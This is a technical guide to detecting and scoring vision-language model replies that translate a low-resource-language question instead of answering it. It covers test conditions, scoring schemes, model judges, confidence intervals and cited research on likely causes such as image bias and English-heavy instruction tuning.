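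One test is to have a native speaker translate the question into a language the model does not know, such as Udmurt. The reply shows what the model writes when it cannot understand the question. Some models may still produce a plausible "translation" by guessing from the image. For example, a photograph of baskets on a market stall makes "How many baskets are there?" easy to guess. If a model does this with Udmurt, its Swahili translations may be guesses as well.

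### Reading the results

The table gives constructed replies from two models to the question "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?", with the photograph of three baskets.

| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and Swahili question | "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | "How many people are at the market?" |
| Photograph and English question | "Three baskets." | "Three baskets." |
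| Swahili question alone | "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | "How are you today?" |
| Photograph, Swahili question and request to translate | "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | "Where is the market?" |
| Photograph, Swahili question and request to answer | "Kuna vikapu vitatu." | "The picture shows a market stall." |
| Photograph and Udmurt question | "I don't recognise this language." | "What fruit is this?" |

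Both models give a translation-only reply in the first row, since an inaccurate translation still counts. Both can count the baskets when the question is in English.

Model A can read the Swahili question and answer it in Swahili, but does so only when told to answer. Without that instruction, it misinterprets the request. It also translates when there is no photograph, so the image does not cause the failure. If it had replied "Sioni picha" (I don't see a picture) in the third row, the image would have been a more likely cause.

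Telling Model B to answer does not help, probably because it can't interpret the question. Its translation changes from one condition to the next and mentions the market only when the photograph is included, which suggests that the model is guessing from the photograph. The same happens with Udmurt.

A model may fail on one question and not the next, so the tester should run every condition on many questions, and repeat each question if the model's replies vary. Even if none of 100 independent questions produces a translation-only reply, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

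## Scoring the replies

Scores should separate translation-only replies from other failures, so marking each reply right or wrong is not enough. For each reply, the scorer should record the language, whether it restates the question, whether it answers the question, and whether the answer is correct. The first three determine what kind of reply it is.

| Language of the reply | Restates the question? | Answers it? | Kind of reply |
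|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Yes or no | Yes | Answer in the right language |
| Another | No | Yes | Wrong-language answer |
| Another | Yes | No | Translation-only reply |
| Another, at least in part | Yes | Yes | Translation followed by an answer |
| Expected | Yes | No | Echo |
| Any | No | No | Refusal, request to rephrase or unintelligible text |

If a test has only a few hundred questions, bilingual speakers can read and label every reply. Larger tests need software to label the replies, and people should then check a sample of the labels, because each automatic step introduces its own kind of error.

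In a hypothetical example, a tester uses a low-resource language, X, to ask a vision-language model 200 questions about images.

| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct answer in X | 92 |
| Wrong answer in X | 38 |
| Correct answer in English | 20 |
| Wrong answer in English | 6 |
| English translation of the question, with no answer | 30 |
| Echo in X | 6 |
| Refusal in English | 8 |

### Identifying the language

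If the tester runs only language identification software, and it makes no mistakes, it will find 136 replies in X and 64 in English, so language fidelity is 68 per cent. The 64 English replies include 30 translations of the question and 20 correct answers, but the software cannot distinguish between them. Counting all 64 as translations would give more than twice the true number. The six echoes count as successes because they are in X.

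Language-identification software makes mistakes, especially with short replies. "3" in reply to a counting question and a brand name read from a sign can both be good answers, but neither belongs to a particular language. Labeling such replies "no language" is safer than accepting the language the software assigns.

Checking the script is simpler but cruder. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, the audit of vision-language models in six Indian languages, flagged any reply longer than 15 characters that contained no characters in the expected script. This flagged 45 per cent of GPT-4o's replies on average, mostly because the model wrote replies such as "The answer is B.", which the prompt allowed. A script check can't distinguish Swahili from English, because both use the Latin alphabet.

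Some languages are also written in more than one script. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on the same questions in the three scripts that Punjabi speakers use, including the Latin alphabet. A program that accepted only the Gurmukhi script would wrongly flag good Punjabi replies in the other two.

A language score measures only one part of a good reply. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, tested language models on text-only instructions in 30 languages. Some instructions named the language the model had to reply in. The table compares accuracy on those instructions with average accuracy across all kinds of instruction, in per cent.

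| Model | Reply in the named language | All instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 38.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 91.8 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4 | 75.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 95.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 79.7 |

Aya-Expanse-32B had the highest language score of the 20 models but was 12 points behind Llama-3.3-70B overall. In one example, a Chinese prompt asked for a joke in Swahili containing the words "Thursday" and "merge". GPT-4o wrote a coherent joke in Chinese and failed. Aya-Expanse-32B passed with a Swahili sentence that was hardly a joke, about a place where people "merge the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday".

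These scores also come from prompts that name a language, so they don't show how often a model would choose Swahili unprompted.

### Deciding whether the reply answers the question

The next step is to compare the reply with the question. A parallel test set already includes an English version of each question, so software can compare an English reply with it directly. A close match suggests a translation, but a full-sentence answer also repeats much of the question. Of the seven words in "There are three baskets in the picture", six also appear in "How many baskets are there in the picture?" An inaccurate translation, such as "How many people are at the market?", shares only four of its seven words with that question. A program that relied on similarity would therefore rate the answer as more likely to be a translation than the translation itself.

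Checking for a question mark helps identify translations, but some translations are not phrased as questions, and some answers end with a question ("There are three. Would you like to know more?"). The scorer still has to decide whether the reply contains anything that could be right or wrong as an answer.

A program usually scores multiple-choice tests by extracting the chosen option from each reply. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, the program took the first Latin letter from A to D that stood alone. If it found none, it took the last capital A, B, C or D anywhere in the reply. For questions with numerical answers, it took the last number.

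These rules can mistake a translation for an answer. An English translation beginning "Compare the two circuits" could count as choosing option C because it contains a capital C, and one ending "after 5 seconds" could count as answering 5. The program could also miss real answers because it did not recognise option letters in Indian scripts, the words for "yes" and "no", or the text of an option.

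The table gives the percentage of replies from which the program could extract nothing, for five of the eight models.

| Model | English | Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | Tamil, Telugu and Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B | 9.1 | 21.9 | 54.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.2 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Aya-Vision-8B's failure rate was highest in Telugu, at 58.9 per cent. Few of this model's failures can have been translations of the question, because only 0.8 per cent of the words in its Indian-language replies were English, and the script check flagged only 2.5 per cent of the replies. Its replies in these languages averaged 310 to 514 characters, compared with 123 in English, so it was probably writing long replies in the user's language without giving an option letter. Some of those replies could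 be echoes, which neither check would catch.

The same audit searched for refusals using English phrases such as "cannot" and "I don't". It found these phrases in fewer than 3 per cent of replies for every model and language. If models also refused in Indian languages, the search missed those refusals and the figures for those languages are too low.

Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, devised a measure that separates unusable replies from wrong answers. Valid Output Recall is the share of replies that follow the labelling scheme in the prompt:

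Valid Output Recall = replies that give an allowed label ÷ all test items

If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", Valid Output Recall counts a mistaken "yes" as valid but not a translation of the question. Toukmaji and Flanigan used it on text-only models in Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai. Models they trained further scored worse on the tasks than models they only prompted, and also gave fewer valid labels. At least some of the lost accuracy therefore came from replies that were not valid labels. Valid Output Recall cannot show whether those replies were translations, refusals or something else, and it needs a fixed set of labels. The attempt rate is a similar measure for open-ended questions.

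Singh and colleagues sorted the errors in their Punjabi test. Across 11,250 replies, 99.59 per cent of the errors were wrong options, 0.41 per cent were empty replies, and none came from formatting. This is direct evidence that these models were not translating questions instead of answering them, at least when the prompt listed four options and told them to copy one out.

### Grading the answers

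After confirming that a reply contains an answer, the scorer grades the answer. One method measures how much of the answer's text overlaps with a reference answer. Another uses a language model to judge whether the two agree.

Tonja and colleagues used both an overlap measure, chrF++, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to score replies to the open-ended questions in their test of African languages. chrF++ counts the short sequences of characters and words that two texts share. The table gives both scores, out of 100, for the questions about Ethiopia.

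| Model and language of the question | Character overlap | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, English | 27.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Amharic | 2.5 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 47.9 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amharic | 42.2 | 55.4 |

For Gemma, the two methods agree in English but give very different results in Amharic, most likely because Gemma answered many of the Amharic questions in English. The instructions around each question were in English, which may have encouraged English replies. A correct English answer shares almost no characters with a reference in the Ethiopic script, but a judge model could still accept it. The scores alone cannot prove that Gemma replied in English, since a judge too lenient with Amharic would produce the same pattern.

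If the explanation is right, the overlap score counts correct English answers as failures, and the judge's score doesn't show that they are in the wrong language. A reply that only translates the question should score badly on both, so neither score would distinguish it from other wrong answers. Recording each reply's language separately would solve the problem with correct English answers, because the judge could then accept a correct answer in any language.

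Character overlap can also raise the score of an echo. The Swahili echo "Picha ina vikapu vingapi?" (How many baskets does the picture have?) shares the word "vikapu" with the reference answer, "Kuna vikapu vitatu". The English answer "There are three baskets" gives the right number but shares no words with the reference answer.

Similarly, an overall mark doesn't show why a reply was poor. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models on eight tasks with output in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. Gemini 1.5 Pro marked each reply from 1 to 100, and two native speakers of each language marked replies on the same scale. A mark of 10 might mean a bad answer, a refusal or a translation of the request.

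Their results also show why a missing score needs its own label. In the basic condition, without a worked example, all six open models score 0.0 on every Swahili task. The lowest possible mark was 1, so these zeros cannot be averages of the judge's marks. Atuhurra and colleagues say elsewhere that they could not compare the open models across all four languages, mainly because Swahili results were missing.

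One of those models, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 60.5 on recognising objects in Swahili when the prompt included a worked example and asked for an explanation. It scored 62.5 in English under the same conditions. The earlier zero therefore does not mean that the model was unable to do the task.

### Using a model as the judge

Narrow questions seem to make model judges more reliable. In *XIFBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same text-only instructions in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They broke each instruction into separate requirements and wrote each one as a yes-or-no question in English, such as "Is each section limited to 2 sentences?" GPT-4o then answered these questions about every reply, given the original English instruction. Replies in all six languages were therefore judged against the same requirements.

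To test the method, Li and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's judgements on 360 pairs of instructions and replies. They also had GPT-4o give each reply a single mark from 1 to 10, and took any mark above 5 to mean that the reply met every requirement. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with people, in per cent.

| Method | English | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
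| One mark from 1 to 10 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 60.9 |

The single mark looks better in Swahili than it is, because two of the three sampled models did so badly that GPT-4o often gave their replies 5 or less. People agreed that those replies did not meet every requirement, but such obvious failures are easy for a judge to spot. But the comparison is a little unfair to the single mark, because the cut-off at 5 is arbitrary.

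The 92.3 per cent for separate questions in Swahili is more impressive than it looks, because a judge that always answered "yes" would do little better than chance in Swahili, though very well in English. On the full test, GPT-4o itself judged that the three models met only about 52 per cent of the requirements in Swahili, compared with about 90 per cent in English.

The same approach would suit a test for translation-only replies. The judge would receive the English version of the question, the reference answer and the reply, and would answer three questions:

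- Does the reply restate the user's question, in any language?
- Does it contain a statement that could be right or wrong as an answer to that question?
- Does that statement agree with the reference answer?

A judge probably makes fewer mistakes on English translations than on replies in language X, since recognising the translations doesn't require proficiency in X. Echoes and answers in X are harder to classify, and confusing the two would distort the attempt rate.

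Other evidence on model judges is less encouraging. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that compared model judges with people. One study measured GPT-4o's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.42, 0.14 and 0.03 on three criteria, with the lowest figure for general quality, and agreement was weaker in some low-resource languages.

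In another study in the review, a model judged legal summaries. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as which articles of law a summary covered, but at only 0.07 on clarity and coherence. This also favours narrow questions, although even 0.30 is a weak correlation.

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one kind of reply is rare. In the constructed test, 30 of the 200 replies are translation-only. A judge that never used that label would agree with people about that label for 85 per cent of replies, but its kappa would be zero. More informative measures are the share of translation-only replies that the judge found and the share of its translation-only labels that were correct.

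### Having people check a sample

The sample has to include replies the software did not flag, or nobody will find the translations it missed. Suppose the software labels 1,500 of 10,000 replies as translation-only. Bilingual speakers read a random 200 of those and confirm 180. They also read a random 400 of the other 8,500 and find eight more translations.

The first sample suggests that 90 per cent of the 1,500 labels are right, which gives 1,350 translation-only replies. The second suggests that the judge missed another 170, or 2 per cent of the remaining 8,500 replies. The corrected total of 1,520 is close to the judge's count because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They may not cancel in another language, so each language needs its own samples.

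The speakers should label the replies without seeing the software's labels, which could influence them. It also helps to have two people label some of the same replies independently. If they often disagree about whether a reply answers the question, the definitions need to be clearer before anyone treats disagreements with the software as its errors.

### Calculating the rates

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs:

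- **Translation-only rate:** translation-only replies ÷ all questions
- **Attempt rate:** replies that try to answer ÷ all questions
- **Overall accuracy:** correct answers ÷ all questions
- **Accuracy among attempts:** correct answers ÷ replies that try to answer

An answer in any language counts as an attempt and can be correct. Overall accuracy is the attempt rate multiplied by accuracy among attempts.

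In the constructed test, the model also receives the same 200 questions in English. It answers 198 of them, 150 correctly, and refuses the other two.

| Measure | Language X | English |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only rate | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | 0% |
| Attempt rate | 156 ÷ 200 = 78% | 198 ÷ 200 = 99% |
| Overall accuracy | 112 ÷ 200 = 56% | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
| Accuracy among attempts | 112 ÷ 156 = 71.8% | 150 ÷ 198 = 75.8% |

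The 112 correct answers in the first column include 20 in English. A user who needs an answer in X gets a correct one 92 times out of 200 (46 per cent), so that figure is worth reporting too.

With only 200 questions, the translation-only rate is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this, contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|0.15 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 200)

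The value 1.96 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10.7 to 20.6 per cent. The interval assumes that the questions are independent, so it would be too narrow if many of them shared the same few photographs. It also does not account for mistakes in the labels.

Overall accuracy is 19 points lower in X than in English. The model attempts fewer questions in X, and its attempts are slightly less accurate. To separate the two effects, the tester can first ask what would happen if only the attempt rate fell, from 99 to 78 per cent, while accuracy among attempts stayed at the English level:

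(0.99 − 0.78) × 0.758 = 0.159, or about 16 points

The rest of the gap comes from the lower accuracy of the answers the model does give in X:

0.78 × (0.758 − 0.718) = 0.031, or about 3 points

Making the changes in the opposite order gives about 15 and 4 points, so the split is approximate. Either way, most of the gap comes from not answering.

The model does not try to answer 44 of the questions in X, and for 30 of those it only translates the question. If it had answered those 30 as accurately as it answers in English, a rough estimate is that it would have got about 23 more right, raising overall accuracy by about 11 points.

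The estimate assumes that the 30 questions are no harder than the rest, which may be wrong if the model tends to translate harder questions. The test set is parallel, so the tester can check how the model did on the same 30 questions in English. If it got only 15 right, fixing the failure would probably add no more than 7 or 8 points.

Published accuracy figures can depend heavily on how researchers score replies without an answer. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, Aya-Vision-8B's drop in accuracy from English was 13.2 points larger in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada than in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when every reply without an extractable answer counted as wrong. Leaving those replies out reduced the difference to 4.5 points, and giving them the credit that random guessing would earn reduced it to 4.1.

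Singh and colleagues excluded empty replies when calculating accuracy in each script. This made little difference to most of their results because empty replies were rare. In the constructed test, excluding all 44 replies without an answer would raise accuracy in X from 56 to 71.8 per cent and shrink the 19-point gap with English to about 4 points.

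## Finding the cause

Four causes seem plausible when a model translates questions instead of answering them. The image may push the model towards English. Some languages may have appeared in training mainly in translation tasks. Instruction tuning may have been mostly in English, or the model may work out the answer but fail to put it into the user's language.

Researchers have studied each of these possible causes while investigating other problems, usually replies in the wrong language. Their findings are relevant because a model that translates a Swahili question into English is also replying in the wrong language. But most of this research explains why the reply is in English but not why it doesn't answer the question.

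### The image

If the image causes the failure, a model that translates a question when given a photograph should answer it when given a written description instead. The description is needed because the model would have nothing to answer from if the image were simply removed. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) made this swap in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* to study the language of models' replies. They took 7,740 tasks in fourteen languages from three sets of questions about images and gave each model every task twice, once with the image and once with a description of it.

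They scored fidelity as 1 if the reply was in the language of the prompt and 0 if it was not. For each task,

image-induced fidelity loss = fidelity with the description − fidelity with the image

The table shows the average loss in percentage points for three models from 2023 and 2024, on the question sets where that loss was smallest and largest.

| Model | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
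| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-Gemma-2B | 42.9 | 52.9 |

Some of these lost replies could be English translations of the question. Hinck and colleagues labelled 1,000 replies by hand to correct errors made by their language-identification software, but they recorded only the language and whether the answer was right. Swahili was not among their fourteen languages, most of which have plenty of training data.

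LLaVA-1.5 had three obvious sources of English bias. Its backbone, Vicuna, was trained mainly on English text. Its vision encoder, CLIP, was trained on English captions. More than 99 per cent of the examples in its image training were also in English. Hinck and colleagues trained fourteen versions of the model with different combinations of these parts, then estimated how much each change affected fidelity when the prompt included an image. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

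| Change | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual backbone in place of Vicuna | +17 | +7 |
| Vision encoder trained without any text in place of CLIP | −20 | −11 |
| Training data machine-translated from English | −16 | −37 |

Only the bilingual backbone helped, and Hinck and colleagues conclude that the problem arises in the backbone. The other two changes made fidelity worse in both languages. They think this may be because the translations were poor or the vision encoder didn't suit the backbones.

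The statistical model also leaves some doubt about the 17 points, because it has no separate term for how a new backbone affects replies to written descriptions. A backbone that wrote more Chinese with or without an image would therefore appear to reduce the effect of the image. The result is good evidence that the backbone affects the language of the reply, but weaker evidence that it changes how the model responds to images in particular.

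Hinck and colleagues then compared the models' internal vectors for images and text. If the connector had made images resemble English text, the image vectors should have been close to those for English words. Instead, a two-dimensional plot showed them in their own cluster, away from every language. The researchers caution that this separation does not prove that the backbone interprets images and text differently.

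They also tried to correct the language inside the backbone. They ran the sentence "Describe this image in detail" and its translation through the model, and took the difference between the two internal states at a layer one-third of the way through. Adding that difference as the model wrote each word cut the average loss from 8.5 to 3.0 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 17.5 to 10.3 in the 13B version.

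In the 7B model, most of the improvement came from one set of 60 questions per language, where the loss in Chinese fell from 23.3 points to 1.7. On the other two sets the changes were small, and some results got worse. The experiment shows that a change inside the backbone can correct the output language, but it can't show that the error started there, because pushing the model towards Chinese should produce more Chinese whatever caused the English output.

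A tester can use the same swap to look for translation-only replies. The tester replaces the photograph with "Picha inaonyesha kibanda cha soko chenye vikapu vitatu vya maembe" (the picture shows a market stall with three baskets of mangoes), then asks the usual question about the number of baskets. If the model answers "Kuna vikapu vitatu" (there are three baskets), the photograph probably contributed to the failure.

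The description also adds Swahili text, which may encourage a Swahili answer. The tester can check this by sending the photograph and the description together. If the model goes back to translating the question, the extra Swahili was not enough to prevent the failure, and the photograph is the more likely cause.

### Languages that training pairs with one task

A model may be able to do a task and write a language without being able to do the task in that language. In *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2026) built a training set to test for this. It had 10 million images with 32 million captions, all in English or German, and 105 million translations from English into German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, each matched to an image. The training data therefore contained a lot of French, but only as the output of a translation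 task.

When the researchers tested captioning in French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, the models wrote in English or German. Giving them the first few words of the caption, such as "La photo montre" (the photo shows), made a large difference to the bigger models. The table gives their average scores in the four languages on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of captions written by people.

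| Model size (parameters) | No opening words | With opening words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 3.5 billion | 0.8 | 24.1 |
| 11.2 billion | 0.9 | 26.6 |

The two larger models could describe a picture in French but did not start in French unaided. The researchers' other measure is consistent with this. With more training, the models became steadily better at predicting each next word of a correct Spanish or Chinese caption. That measure supplies all the earlier words, so the model only has to continue the caption and never has to choose its language.

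Only part of the improvement comes from the choice of language. The opening words also raised the largest model's English score, from 24.3 to 39.3, probably because they brought its captions closer to the style of the reference captions. Size is also not the only cause of the jump between 1 billion and 3.5 billion parameters, because the two larger models used a different text decoder, which was already much better at predicting text in these languages before training.

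After Spravil and colleagues trained the models further on captions in all six languages, none of the models needed the opening words, and the largest scored 46.3. This supports the idea that the models had failed because their earlier training lacked this combination of task and language.

The models in the study captioned images as asked, but in the wrong language, so the study does not show a model translating its prompt. They are also encoder-decoders, in which one network processes the image and the request and another generates the reply, whereas most current vision-language models do both in a single backbone.

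Training of this kind could produce translation-only replies only if the language of the question prompted the model to translate. That could happen if the model had seen Swahili mainly in translation exercises. The direction of those exercises would probably matter too. Spravil and colleagues trained their models to translate out of English, while a model that turns a Swahili question into English is translating the other way. Nobody seems to have tested whether training in either direction makes a model translate questions it should answer.

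A simple test is to send the model other kinds of Swahili text with the same photograph, such as a greeting, a statement, or a request for a list of fruits. If the model translates all of them, it probably treats Swahili itself as a cue to translate. If it translates only questions about the photograph, the problem is narrower and may come from a lack of Swahili image questions in the training data.

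Someone able to train models could test whether translation data causes the problem by training one copy of a model on Swahili sentences paired with their English translations, and another on the same Swahili and English sentences unpaired. If only the first copy translated questions instead of answering them, the pairing would be the likely cause. A third copy, trained only to translate from English into Swahili, would show whether the direction of translation matters.

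### Instruction tuning in English

Text-only models can stop replying in the user's language when developers tune them on English instructions. In *Respond in my Language*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 English instructions and replies, then gave it 70 questions in each of ten other languages. It replied in the language of the question 54 per cent of the time, and the rate fell as training went on. Llama-2-Chat, which had much more tuning, mostly in English, replied in the language of the question only 18 per cent of the time.

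Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with Bayes' rule:

P(reply | question) = P(question | reply) × P(reply) ÷ P(question)

Tuning on English examples raises P(reply | question) for English questions and replies. By Bayes' rule, this can happen because P(reply) rises, which makes English replies more likely whatever the question. The model would then favour English even when the question is in French. But P(question | reply) could rise instead, so Bayes' rule does not prove this explanation.

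The researchers gave the model questions in French, German and Swedish and measured the probabilities of two versions of the same reply, one in English and one in the language of the question. As tuning went on, the English version became more probable than the other.

Two further results make a convincing case that English tuning is the cause. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the English examples with Chinese ones, the model replied in the right language 98 per cent of the time on average, although Chinese was the only one of the ten test languages in the training data. When they combined Llama-2-Chat's word scores with those of the original, untuned model, the share of replies in the right language rose from 18 to 73 per cent. The untuned model evidently still tended towards the language of the question.

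Vision-language models often go through English-heavy tuning twice, first in the backbone and again during visual instruction tuning. The second round may not have the same effect as the first, since translating LLaVA's image training data into Chinese or German made fidelity worse in Hinck and colleagues' experiments. The two studies are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues mixed Chinese with English, while Hinck and colleagues replaced all of the English data with translations from a fairly small model. For now, the evidence against English tuning is much stronger for text than for images.

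This explanation also has a more basic problem when applied to translation-only replies, because English instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks Llama-2-Chat in Chinese how to manage time better, and the model answers the question, but in English. English tuning can explain why a translation-only reply is in English, but it would explain the missing answer only if the model had learned to treat only English questions as something to answer.

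With an open model, a tester can measure whether tuning made translation more likely. This requires a copy of the model from before instruction tuning and one from after it. The tester gives both copies the Swahili question about the baskets and calculates how probable each finds several fixed replies. Zhang and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the probability over the *N* tokens in a reply:

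score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Scores closer to zero mean more probable replies. The values in this table are constructed.

| Reply | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kuna vikapu vitatu." | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| "There are three baskets." | −1.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |

In this example, tuning raised the probability of the English translation and the English answer by the same amount. It moved the model towards English without favouring translation over answering, so something else must explain the missing answer. If the translation had gained much more than the answer, the tuning data would be worth checking. The changes in probability are more informative than the scores themselves, because the words of a translation are easy to predict once it has begun.

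### From an answer to the user's language

A model might work out that there are three baskets but fail to express this in Swahili. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that text-only models first solve a task in a largely language-independent form, then convert the result into the language of the reply in their last few layers. They attribute many failures in low-resource languages to this conversion.

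They tested this on single words. Two models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which gave 108 language pairs. The researchers examined the layers with a method called the logit lens, which converts the internal state at a layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. If the right concept appeared in some other language at an earlier layer but the final word was wrong, they blamed the conversion. Roughly,

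conversion's share of failures = failures where the right concept appeared earlier ÷ all failures

This share was above half in 65 per cent of language pairs for Aya and 78 per cent for Llama. For Llama translating from Spanish to Marathi, it was 91 per cent.

The language of the input made a large difference, as Aya's averages show (in per cent).

| Language of the input word | Right concept at an earlier layer | Conversion's share of failures |
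|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6 | 71.6 |
| Hindi | 76.1 | 59.6 |
| Telugu | 25.3 | 17.5 |

Aya does not officially support Telugu, and it mostly failed to understand the Telugu words. When both the question and the expected answer are in a low-resource language, a model may fail to understand the question before it has an answer to convert into that language.

The measure probably exaggerates the role of conversion. The final output had to match a word in one particular language, but an early layer could succeed with the right word in almost any language, and the researchers counted the best of several layers. Bafna and colleagues also limit their claim to word translation. When they repeated the test on four language pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, conversion caused a smaller but still large share of the failures.

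If the model failed to convert its answer to the question about the baskets into Swahili, it would probably output "three" in English or a garbled Swahili word. A translation of the question is harder to explain this way, because the model would have to carry forward the meaning of the question instead of the answer.

The logit lens offers a partial test. A tester can ask a question with a one-word answer, such as how many baskets are in a photo of three, and look for "three" in the middle layers at the point where the reply begins. If it is there and the model still writes "How many baskets", the model had an answer but did not give it. If it is missing, the result is less clear, because the model may work out the number only when it reaches that point in a sentence.

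#### The parts that choose the language

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates the content of an answer from its language more directly. It studies Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and mainly its attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the input to another. The researchers ran the model twice, with a different image and a question in a different language each time, then copied the output of chosen heads from one run into the other.

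In a test with coloured shapes, two groups of attention heads had different effects on the model's answer. Copying 32 "gaze heads", which read the relevant part of the image, changed the shape the model named in 82 per cent of cases. Copying 16 "language heads" changed the language in 95 per cent. Neither intervention ever had the other's effect. The final layers then combined the shape and the language into a word.

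Gandikota and colleagues also asked questions about ordinary photographs, such as which animals were in them. When they fixed the language heads at their average output for English, 96.5 per cent of the non-English answers switched to English. This figure measures the effect of the intervention, not how often the unaltered model fails. On the coloured shapes, the unaltered model always answered correctly in the language of the question.

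In the shapes test, the altered model still named the right shape every time, but in English. Interfering with the choice of language therefore made the model answer in the wrong language, not translate the question. If the same holds for other models, a fault in the language heads alone would not make a model translate a question instead of answering it.

The researchers worked mainly with English, German, French and Chinese, so the findings may not apply to Swahili. When they switched off the 16 heads, the model fell back to English in nearly all German runs and 88 per cent of French ones, but in none of the Chinese ones, because other parts of the model also carried the information that the question was in Chinese. The signal identifying a low-resource language might be weaker than the one for German, and the model might then fall back to English even with the heads on, but nobody has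 tested this.

These methods could help separate the two faults in a translation-only reply. Gandikota and colleagues changed the language of an answer by adding a single vector to the model's internal state, much as Hinck and colleagues did. A tester could push a model towards Swahili while it is translating the question about the baskets. If it then writes "Kuna vikapu vitatu", the choice of language was probably the main problem. If it writes an echo, such as "Picha ina vikapu vingapi?", it is still restating the question instead of answering it, even in the right language.

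#### Images that become meaningful late

The model could also have the image but form a meaningful representation of it too late to help. Du and colleagues explain poor accuracy on non-English questions about images this way, because text in LLaVA-1.5 moves close to English long before the image vectors match the names of objects.

The tests covered seven languages, including Swahili. Replacing the photograph with noise changed the share of English words that the logit lens found by an average of less than 0.1 percentage points over the first ten layers of the 7B model, and by 1.2 points in the 13B model. The effects were similarly small in several newer models.

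Du and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use every word the logit lens can find, and that noise is itself an unusual input. Their attempt to fix the problem provides better evidence, since accuracy rose on most of their tests when they trained LLaVA-1.5 to form image content earlier.

The delay before image vectors become meaningful does not explain translation-only replies very well. It should be just as long when the question is in English, and the model answers those questions. The delay could explain why a model misreads an ambiguous Swahili word, but not why it translates a question accurately without answering it.

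A tester can check whether the image's content matters by replacing the photograph with noise. If the model translates the question with the photograph and with noise, but not with a written description, any image is probably enough to trigger the failure. The tester can also keep the photograph and ask something that doesn't depend on it, such as "Mbwa ana miguu mingapi?" (How many legs does a dog have?). If the model answers that and translates only the questions about the photograph, it has trouble using the image when the question is in Swahili, either because of the delay or because it never saw such questions in training.

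### Matching results to causes

The tests that need only new prompts are the best place to start because they work on any model, including commercial ones. Comparing probabilities, reading internal layers and adding vectors require an open model. The problem may have more than one cause. For example, English tuning could bias the backbone towards English, while a lack of Swahili image questions in the training data could keep it from learning to answer them.

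No study has tested any of these causes on translation-only replies. In the table, "inference" means the link to the cause is a reasonable guess from research on other failures. The two rows with direct evidence concern those other failures and help rule those failures out.

| Result | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Translates with the photograph, answers with a written description | The image | Inference from Hinck and colleagues, who measured only the language of replies |
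| Translates with the photograph and with a description | The backbone or its training | Inference from the same study |
| Translates Swahili greetings and statements as well as questions | Training that paired Swahili with translation | Inference; Spravil and colleagues show only that a task and a language can fail to combine |
| Translates questions about the photograph, answers general ones | Few image questions in Swahili, or image content that forms too late | Inference from Spravil and colleagues and Du and colleagues |
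| Answers correctly, but in English | English-heavy instruction tuning | Direct evidence in text-only models from Zhang and colleagues; this is a wrong-language answer |
| Tuning raises the probability of a translation more than that of an English answer | The instruction-tuning data | Inference; no study has made this comparison |
| Right concept in the middle layers, wrong word in the reply | Failure to convert the answer into the user's language | Direct evidence for single words in text-only models from Bafna and colleagues |
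| A push towards Swahili produces a Swahili answer | Weak control over the language of the reply | Inference from Gandikota and colleagues |
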